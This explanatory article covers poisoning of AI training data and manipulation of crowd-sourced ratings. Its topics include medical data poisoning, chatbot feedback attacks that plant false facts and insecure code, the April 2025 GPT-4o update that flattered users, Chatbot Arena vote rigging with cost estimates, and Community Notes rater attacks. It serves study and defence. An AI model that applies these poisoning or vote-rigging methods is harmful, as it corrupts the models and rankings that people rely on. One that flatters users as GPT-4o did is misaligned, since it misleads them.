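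Later instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference for a company. But in the medical experiment, TechSpot reported, neither instruction tuning nor more careful prompts reduced the effect much. The kind of instruction data may explain the difference, because general examples of helpful chat are unlikely to correct a specific false claim about a vaccine.

The poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical language models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work. A general medical test contains few questions about any one subject, so a model could learn several falsehoods about vaccines and still score almost as well. A developer who relied on those scores would release the model without noticing the falsehoods.

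Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer, then looks for the claimed relationship between them in a graph that experts have validated. If the graph doesn't contain it, the program flags the statement as possible misinformation. The check caught about 90% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the technology site Hackster.

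This check examines the model's answer, so it would work whether the model had learned the falsehood in training or retrieved it just before answering. It would probably also flag correct findings that are too new to be in the graph. It suits medicine, where validated graphs exist and most facts change slowly. Nobody has a comparable database for recent events in Ukraine, the Pravda network's main subject.

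### Cheap text and scarce coverage

Poisoning 0.001% of a training set of ten trillion tokens would take 200,000 articles, which would cost $500 at the medical experiment's price. The Pravda network published that many articles every 12 days in 2025. Producing the text is therefore not an obstacle, and operators who spend more are paying for something other than the writing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days, reportedly to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. A language model could have written the text for less than $5, but the advertising firm behind the site received nearly $1 million through subcontracts from the Israeli government.

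Getting the articles into the training set is harder, and the medical experiment skipped that step. Crawlers would have to capture roughly 15,000 of an operator's English pages for 2,000 articles to remain after filters like those for Dolma 3. The Pravda network publishes more than 15,000 pages a day across all its languages, but its English site took about a year to get 40,000 pages into Common Crawl. DFRLab found that the site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them, so publishing more would not necessarily get more pages archived.

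An attacker's share of the text on a subject also depends on how much honest text crawlers collect, and they are collecting less of it from state-owned and publicly funded news outlets. Li, Haider and colleagues found that, among English pages from these outlets in FineWeb, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent jump came from a decline in pages from independent outlets, many of which had begun to block crawlers, while the controlled outlets mostly stayed available. State-owned and publicly funded outlets together supplied only 0.19% of the English data in 2025, so the change matters mainly for subjects that few other sites cover.

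Published articles have less text to compete with in smaller languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual version and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, compared with 1.0% of the Russian pages. More than half of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian come from outlets under government control. An operator who published a few thousand articles on a subject in one of these languages could become a major source on it, even if the same number in English would hardly count.

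## Upvotes and downvotes on chatbot answers

Chatbot companies also collect training data from their own users, so an attacker who rates answers doesn't have to wait for a crawler. ChatGPT and Claude both have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation after a user clicks either button, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them.

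### How ratings enter training

The most direct way to use ratings is to train the model on the rated answers themselves. A method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per answer. It gives each rated answer the loss

loss = 1 − *σ*(*f* × *β* × (*r* − *z*)),

where *f* is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The number *r* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since the tuning began, *z* measures how far the model has changed overall, and *β* is a constant. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss, which makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Nothing in the formula identifies the user who clicked.

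Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone preferred one answer to the other. Companies can also use ratings to train a reward model, a separate model used to score answers in the best-known form of preference tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's answers.

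Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a Love reaction. At that rate, ordinary users produce 200 Love reactions in about 200,000 messages, while an attacker who reacts to every answer can produce as many in 200 messages.

Developers nevertheless considered a lone user fairly harmless. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) traces this confidence to several assumptions. Companies combine ratings from so many people that one person's should hardly matter. Researchers had often described preference tuning as shallow, affecting a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge. Users cannot write the answers they rate, so they can only reward what the model has already said.

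Earlier experiments with poisoned preference data did not test the last assumption. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. But such experiments typically let the attacker control both the prompts and the answers.

### Rewarding false answers

In a study first posted in July 2025, Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompts the model in a way that sometimes produces a false statement, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones.

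An attacker can upvote a false statement only if the model sometimes produces it, and upvotes cannot make it more likely if the model already produces it every time. In the simplest case, where the model chooses between two answers and gives the false one with probability *p*, the average effect of a prompt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The models in the study were fairly close to this, with GPT-5 giving the false answer 43% of the time and the two smaller models 47% and 68%.

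The researchers trained Zephyr 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5 7B. They did not try to change GPT-5 itself. Each training set combined the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 rated answers were poisoned.

One experiment used a made-up animal called the "wag". After training with KTO, the model had to choose between a statement that described the wag as a real animal and one that did not. When the attacker's prompts had included the question that the researchers later asked, the model chose the false description 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. When the prompts had not included the question, it did so 51% of the time.

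The other experiments used fake financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and code with a security flaw.

| What the attacker rewarded | Multiple-choice tests after the attack | Open-ended answers after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65% (5% before) | hardly any effect |
| Fake financial news | 81% (34% before) | hardly any effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

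The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data in the fake-news experiment. A hundred poisoned ratings had a statistically significant effect. Even when they were mixed with 10,000 clean ratings, the model chose the fake news 73% of the time. As with the hidden trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

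The training procedure helps to explain this. The model went through the ratings once and adjusted its parameters after every batch of 33. If 100 ratings are poisoned, each batch contains an average of 1.65 poisoned ratings over about 61 batches when the total is 2,000, and 0.33 over about 306 batches when the total is 10,100. The model learns from 100 poisoned ratings either way. Clean ratings counteract them only if they pull the model in the opposite direction, and Hillel and colleagues suspect that most clean ratings had little to do with the attacker's claim.

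This is also a reason to be cautious about the 73%. The clean ratings came from a general dataset, but a real chatbot's users would ask about the S&P 500 too, and some would downvote an answer that reported an imaginary crash. The experiment shows that 100 false ratings can survive among 10,000 ratings about other things, but not that they would survive among as many honest ratings of answers about the stock market.

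### Open-ended answers and other training methods

The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. A model that guesses between two options picks the false one half the time, so a rise from 5% to 51% could mean that the model was guessing, not that it had learned that wags exist. People also rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose from, and would instead ask what a wag is.

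When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the invented facts and fake news hardly appeared. With training sets of up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to answering as it had before, so even 2,000 poisoned ratings were too few. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues expect larger numbers to work better, which is plausible, but an attacker who supplies half of all the ratings is not small.

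Part of the gap may come from the training settings. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and went through the data three times instead of once, because the model could otherwise break down. In the hidden-trigger experiments, changing the learning rate greatly changed how many examples an attack needed.

The researchers also put false question-and-answer pairs directly into the training data, as someone with access to the company's systems could. With 200 of these pairs among 2,000 examples, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new facts. An ordinary user's attack is weaker because the model learns the false statement in response to a contrived prompt and must then apply it to a normal question.

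Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned ratings. The test asked for a program that fetches data from a cryptocurrency exchange, and the insecure version switched off the check that the program is connected to the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier than planting a false fact, which has to replace what the model would otherwise say. The model could already write both versions of the code, so the ratings only had to change which one it favoured. If they are right, ratings work poorly for spreading a new rumour and are better suited to encouraging bad behaviour the model has already learned.

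The effect was also much smaller with DPO. The same 200 poisoned examples produced the false claim in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The 11% is far below the 65% for KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. The DPO results still show that the problem isn't confined to KTO.

They did not test a reward model, which is what OpenAI and Meta have trained on such ratings. A reward model might pass on false facts less well. Meta's, trained on Love reactions, was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. An upvote for a false claim would probably teach such a model more about the answer's wording than about its content.

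Theoretical results are mixed on how large an attacker must be. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived bounds on how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs with a reward model and with DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites their work as proof that misleading a system with a reward model may take a large poisoned dataset. But *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, with one method of combining different people's preferences, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the result arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that makes no difference to anyone else. With a thumbs-up button, users can exaggerate only by clicking it on many answers.

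Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial chatbots may have safeguards they could not test. They informed the major companies about the attack.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Ordinary users had already helped to change ChatGPT without anyone organising them. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, The New York Times). OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

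OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings may have contributed to the problem. During this stage of training, the model writes answers and the company scores them with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

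The same preference then helped the model pass its final tests. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures that included their ratings. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data may have contributed. The New York Times reports more definitely that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. But the March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, even though OpenAI says it added the extra signal only in the April update. The bias is also not limited to feedback buttons. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study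 in which models of human preferences often favoured a well-written flattering answer over a more accurate one.

The model became more flattering overall because many users shared a preference for flattery and could express it on any subject. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A botnet that wanted to make the model rude instead would have to outweigh the honest ratings of polite answers on all those subjects, whereas the attacker in the MIT study had no competing ratings to outweigh because nobody else was rating answers about the wag.

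### How much a company lets ratings count

The effect of ratings also depends on how much weight the company gives them. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight of predicted Love reactions. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight of Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
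|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The model said goodbye more often because users tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user was not leaving.

This accident allows a rough estimate of how many false reactions could change a model's style. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Meta's training data contained 100,000 messages with hearts. If 0.72% of all messages contained "bye", as in the version trained without Love reactions, then about 1,440 of those 100,000 did, which is 720 more than if users had been indifferent to the word. An operator might therefore need fewer than a thousand false hearts to make another phrase look equally popular.

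The estimate is probably too low, because users also rewarded many other friendly farewells, which pushed the model in the same direction. It also assumes that every false heart enters the training data. If Meta selected one heart in a hundred, the operator would need 72,000 false hearts. Han and colleagues did not experiment with false reactions, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

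### Filtering the ratings

Companies have become more careful with ratings, mainly because honest ones misled them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for flattery, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users seemed to like the model. These measures should catch another broad change in personality, but they would be less effective against a narrow change, such as a preference for insecure code when a program connects to one particular website.

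*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more restrictive approach at Meta, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers found that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Meta instead had the chatbot write several candidate answers and used the predicted thumbs-up only as an additional score for choosing among them. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgements.

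This arrangement reduces an attacker's influence, because false ratings can affect only which candidate Meta chooses and must compete with the annotators' preferences. To keep the data varied, Meta also removed very similar prompts and limited each character to 3% of the conversations. Removing similar prompts would probably also eliminate much of an attack like the one in the MIT study, which relied on hundreds of prompts about the same claim.

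Not every system filters so heavily. Han and colleagues tried removing ratings that punished the chatbot for refusing unsafe requests, but this made little difference. They decided against major filtering and relied on the separate safety score to limit the damage from hostile examples left in the data. That score can stop a model from learning to help with crimes, but there is no obvious reason it would penalize a harmless-looking false claim about an animal.

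A language model could also check the feedback. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on training coding assistants, describes a system that looks for praise and complaints in users' replies. A judge model, Qwen-Plus, records both what the user thought of the assistant's work and whether that opinion was fair. Such a judge could reject an upvote for insecure code, since the flaw is visible in the answer. It would have more trouble with false news about an event too recent to be in its training data.

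Companies have a reason to filter feedback even without attackers, because honest users can give unreliable feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used feedback from real chat logs to train models. Including what users said, not just whether they were satisfied, improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how many ratings the company accepts from each. One person could supply the 200 ratings in the MIT study from a single account in a few hours. If a company used at most one rating per account, the attacker would need at least 200 accounts, and more if the company trained on only a sample of the ratings. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's identity before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but whoever trains on the data cannot tell whether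 200 upvotes came from 200 people or one, so the company has to apply any limit per account before it removes the link.

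## Votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot companies can decide how much their own users' ratings count, but they have less control over votes on independent websites. The best known of these is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena then shows the visitor the models' names and uses the votes to rank the models.

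The ranking comes from a simple machine learning model that learns one score for each chatbot from the public's votes. A botnet operator with enough accounts could try to shift those scores, as with any other model trained on crowd-sourced data.

### How votes become scores

Arena's *FAQ* explains that it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from contests between pairs. If chatbots A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

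*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A) / 400)).

Each chatbot's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each chatbot a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the leader 64%. The number 400 only sets the scale, which comes from chess ratings. A program searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

If a leaderboard has only two chatbots, A and B, and A has won 60 of their 100 contests, A leads by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 rating points. Twenty false votes for B would make the result 60 to 60 and erase the lead.

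| Honest votes | Share won by A | A's lead in points | False votes for B to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 70 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 70 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 50.1% | 0.7 | 20 |

An attacker therefore needs more false votes when there are more honest votes and when the gap between the two chatbots is wider. If the leader is only just ahead, few false votes are needed to overtake it, even if there are ten thousand honest votes.

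### What the votes affect

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Leaderboard Hacking* that leaderboard rankings influence which models people use, which in turn affects developers' publicity, funding and revenue. Investors valued Arena itself at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

The votes may also end up in training data. Arena's *How It Works* says Arena shares some user feedback with developers "to help them build better models". In May 2025, LMArena's policy allowed developers who tested an unreleased model to receive up to 20% of the votes. Neither document says whether developers train on the votes themselves, but if developers used them for preference tuning, false votes could work like the false ratings in the MIT study.

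False votes could also change which model the public gets, even if no model is trained on them. Developers test unreleased versions on Arena under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. If a developer releases whichever version scores best, false votes can determine which one it releases.

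Testing many versions can also raise a developer's rank without any false votes. If 27 equally good versions each took part in 3,000 evenly matched contests, luck would make the best score about 13 points too high on average. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in.

### Three thousand votes and 206,000 interactions

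Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack using 1.67 million real votes from about 477,000 users. They worked with Arena's developers and did not manipulate the live leaderboard.

To change a model's rank, an attacker must first identify which anonymous answer comes from that model, the target. A simple classifier trained on the models' earlier answers could identify it with about 95% accuracy. In the simulation, the attacker voted for the target whenever the classifier recognised it, and otherwise did not vote. The researchers counted both the votes and the interactions, meaning all the prompts the attacker submitted.

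| Target | Honest votes | Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The attacker needed so many interactions because the target model rarely appeared. With 129 models and two in each contest, a given model appears in about one contest in 65, or about 3,200 times in 206,000 contests, which is close to the 3,127 votes.

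The vote count seems to leave out the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly recognised the target in 5% of the contests without it, the attacker would cast about 10,000 more votes for the wrong models. These votes would mostly cancel out, but they would count towards any limit on votes.

LLaMA 13B, the lowest-ranked model in the study, took fewer false votes to move because it had fewer honest ones. If a model faces only evenly matched opponents whose scores stay fixed, raising its score by 10 points takes false votes equal to about 3% of its honest votes. That is 72 for a model with LLaMA's total and about 1,400 for one with Claude's. In the simulation, a rise of four places took about eight times as many votes for Claude as for LLaMA, not the 20 times expected from their vote totals alone, because the score gaps between neighbouring models also matter. Claude needed 322 votes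 to rise one place and another 2,045 to rise a second.

Relative to its honest votes, LLaMA needed more false votes than Claude to move on the leaderboard. The 381 false votes for LLaMA equaled 16% of its honest total, while the 3,127 for Claude equaled 7%.

### The cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues also give a formula for the total cost:

*C* = ⌈*N* / *m*⌉ × *a* + *N* × *b* + *d*.

Here *N* is the number of actions (votes or interactions), *m* is the most actions one account may perform, *a* is the price of an account, *b* is the price of an action, and *d* is the fixed cost of learning to recognise models. The brackets mean the number of accounts is rounded up.

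The researchers put *d* at $440 at most, since they used 200 prompts and collecting enough answers to each one from 30 models cost about $2.20. Without any limits, a single account could do everything else almost for free, so the total cost would be about $440.

They did not estimate prices for accounts or for CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from bots. The next table uses assumed prices of 10 cents for an account with an email address, $1 for one with a verified phone number, and a fifth of a cent for getting past a CAPTCHA. It is based on the 206,000 interactions that took Claude from fifth place to first.

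| Defence | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Cost of CAPTCHAs | Total with the fixed $440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | almost nothing | none | $440 |
| Email login, 100 interactions per account | 2,060 | $206 | none | $646 |
| Phone login, 100 interactions per account | 2,060 | $2,060 | none | $2,500 |
| Phone login, 10 interactions per account | 20,600 | $20,600 | none | $21,040 |
| The same, with a CAPTCHA for every interaction | 20,600 | $20,600 | $412 | $21,452 |

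At these prices, CAPTCHAs add little. Logins and limits work best together because the total cost of accounts is the price of each one multiplied by the number needed. Even $21,000 would be a small expense for a company that expected first place to bring in customers.

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how the limit is defined. If the limit of 100 interactions applied per day instead of over an account's lifetime, 69 accounts could complete the attack in 30 days. If it applied only to votes, an attacker could cast the 3,127 votes with 32 accounts. A low limit on votes would inconvenience few people, since the average user in the dataset cast only 3.5, but it would discard votes from the site's most active honest users.

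Huang and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would reject or give less weight to previously used prompts. An attacker who had to spend $2.20 on a new prompt for every interaction would pay about $453,000. If the rule covered only prompts that led to a vote, the cost would be about $6,900. Both figures assume that the classifier must be trained separately for each prompt, which later work showed to be unnecessary.

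### Voting on other models' contests

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attacker that voted in every contest, including those without the target, the model it was trying to promote. This can work because a model's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. If the target is just behind model B, a false vote for model C over B lowers B's score and brings the target closer to overtaking it.

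They used about 1.7 million real votes and six target models, which started at 92nd place on average. The table compares this attack with versions in which the attacker promoted the target only in contests where it appeared. The number of contests includes those in which the attacker did not vote, so it corresponds to the number of interactions in Huang and colleagues' work.

| Contests | Places gained by acting only when the target appears | Places gained by voting in every contest |
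|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 to 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 12 to 13 | 21 to 22 |

Min and colleagues say that "hundreds" of false votes can improve a model's ranking. That is plausible for a rise of one place in the crowded middle of the leaderboard, since 5,000 votes produced an average rise of five places, but much less plausible near the top. In a test with 22 other models, the same method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from fifth to fourth place and left GPT-4o mini in fourth. The average gain was about two places, compared with one for the simpler attack.

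The attack also depends on recognising every model instead of just one. The researchers trained a classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it was right about 80% of the time on prompts it had not seen. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the contests, the average gain from 20,000 contests fell from ten places to between four and six. Honest votes arriving at the same time had less effect, as even 100,000 of them reduced the gain by only about one place.

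Voting in every contest takes fewer interactions but many more votes. In 20,000 contests, an attacker who votes only when the target appears casts about 310 votes. At 100 votes per account, that attacker would need four accounts, while one who votes every time would need 200. Limiting votes is therefore a better defence against the newer attack, which votes every time, and limiting interactions is better against the older one.

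### Close contests and larger leaderboards

The top place sometimes depends on very few votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest changes that would put a different model first. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough.

An attacker could not easily exploit this. Ordinary users cannot reverse or remove other people's votes, or choose which models they see. The dataset contained 64 models, which form 2,016 pairs. If all nine added votes had to be for the same pair, an attacker would need about 18,000 contests to see that pair nine times.

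The size of a dataset was also a poor guide to the security of its top place. In a set of 10,501 votes on web development, the researchers could not change the leader even by adding 5% more votes, or about 525. In the larger set, the first two models were presumably almost tied. A leaderboard can reduce this problem by showing the uncertainty in its scores. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required one model to lead another by more than the margin of error, changing the order took 13 times as many votes on average.

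Fleisig and colleagues tested how the number of false votes needed to raise a model's rank changes as a leaderboard grows. They started with about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes, and some could rise as many as 20 places with up to 10,000. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so a rise of two or three places there might take about 100,000 false ones. Its leaderboards for code and search are closer in size to the one in the experiment.

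Each honest vote on a model makes its score harder to move, so an attacker needs more votes as honest votes accumulate. The number of documents needed to plant a hidden trigger did not grow in this way.

The text leaderboard's five million votes do less to protect a newly listed model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model can join the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes. At that point, about 30 false votes would raise its score by 10 points if its opponents were evenly matched. Under the April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena may also show new models more often, which reduces the number of interactions an attacker needs for each vote. The effect of a fixed number of false votes shrinks as honest votes accumulate, but by then the publicity around the launch may be over.

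Fleisig and colleagues also found that an attacker can manipulate the ranking without casting false votes. Models differ in which languages they handle well, so an attacker can submit many prompts in a language that suits the target model and vote honestly for the better answer. In the simulation, prompts in Hungarian raised Reka Core, a model from 2024, from 33rd place to 18th. Some models moved after only 500 such prompts. A large group of real Hungarian speakers would have the same effect, so removing every bot would not eliminate the problem. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight in the ranking.

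### Defences and known attacks

In a note published with Huang and colleagues' study in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard", though attacks may have gone unnoticed. The later studies also used simulations, so they do not show whether anyone has manipulated the real ranking.

The site's protections at the time included bot detection, limits on use and a filter that discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. By May 2025, LMArena had added an automated bot check to every chat and vote. Its policy also listed a daily limit on votes from each IP address, removal of the most frequently repeated prompts, and a delay before publishing new rankings so that staff could deal with problems. On September 17, 2025, LMArena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according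 to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, such a filter could detect an attacker who voted at random when the target model was absent, but an attacker whose other votes agreed with the public ranking looked much like an honest user. Making the published scores slightly less accurate made that attacker easier to detect. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. This reduced an attacker's gain from voting in every contest from about ten places to six or seven. It would also discard many honest votes, since a model with a 29% chance should win 29% of the time.

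Fleisig and colleagues recommend requiring voters to log in and verify their identity, so that an attack would take many people acting together. Arena has done only part of this. According to its instructions for new users in April 2026, visitors could explore the site without logging in, and an account required only a Google login or an email address. Users with accounts get higher limits, which Arena describes as a protection against automated use.

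Users have reportedly tried to manipulate votes on at least one smaller leaderboard, 3D Arena, where people compare AI-generated 3D objects. Its operator introduced logins to prevent cheating and bots. In a later post, *Preventing cheating*, dylanebert reported that some users were still trying to skew the votes against certain models and that the site now excluded some users from the count, but did not say how many people were involved or whether they used bots.

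## Fake raters in Community Notes and recommender systems

A leaderboard counts every vote equally, but the social network X designed Community Notes, its fact-checking system, to discount agreement among like-minded people. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree have found it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

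X publishes the code that scores the notes and releases the ratings after 48 hours, so an attacker can study the system in detail. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's developers said they could not simply add up the votes when the data and code were this open. X instead adapted matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use to predict what people will like.

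### How matrix factorisation works

A website's ratings form a table, or matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because nobody rates everything. Matrix factorisation predicts the missing ratings by giving each user and item a position, made up of one or more numbers. A program starts with arbitrary positions and adjusts them until the ratings they predict are as close as possible to the real ones.

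Nobody tells the program what the positions mean. On a film site, one of the numbers might turn out to measure a taste for violence. Community Notes uses a single number, which typically corresponds to political orientation, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

*r* = *μ* + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u × *f*_n,

where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. The constant *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*_u is how generous the user is, and *f*_u and *f*_n are the positions of the user and the note. The remaining term, *i*_n, is the note's quality score. It captures the support for a note that neither generous raters nor political agreement can explain. X normally publishes a note only if this score is above 0.40.

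In the following example, four people have rated the same four notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, *μ* is 0.5, no rater is unusually generous, and each rater's position is either −1 or +1.

| | Rater A (−1) | Rater B (−1) | Rater C (+1) | Rater D (+1) | Note's position | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Note 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
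| Note 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Politics completely explains the ratings of notes 1 and 2, so their quality scores are 0. For rater A and note 1, for example, the prediction is 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1. If D had not rated note 1, the model would predict 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0, and a recommender system would not show D the note. Only note 4 scores high enough for X to publish it.

Suppose 1,000 more people at −1 rate note 1 helpful. Its approval rises to 99.8%, but its quality score stays at 0 because the model already predicts that people at −1 will like it. Nine new helpful ratings from people at +1 would raise the score to 0.41. An attacker can therefore succeed with nine accounts that appear to belong to the other side, but not with any number of accounts at −1 alone.

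### Suppressing every note from one side

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how many dishonest raters the system can withstand. It runs X's scoring program on simulated ratings because nobody knows which real raters are honest or which real notes deserve to appear. Each simulated dataset has 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as on X.

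The dishonest raters could recognise notes that were good enough to publish, and they rated them as if they were bad. When about 12% of all raters did this to every good note, the system published only bad notes. When the dishonest raters attacked good notes only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to have the same effect.

In another version, the dishonest raters coordinated to attack only the good notes of one political leaning and rated all others honestly. The attack began to affect the targeted notes when about 5% of raters took part, and at about 20% the system suppressed all of them. The share of that leaning's notes that the system published fell from around 20% to 1%, while notes of the other leaning were hardly affected. The attack was easier when the honest raters were polarised or rated mostly one side's notes. Depending on these conditions,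 suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters.

X's program tries to exclude unreliable raters by ignoring anyone whose past ratings agree with the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked well until dishonest raters made up about 12% of the total. Beyond that, they influenced so many decisions that their ratings agreed with the results, and the filter no longer excluded them.

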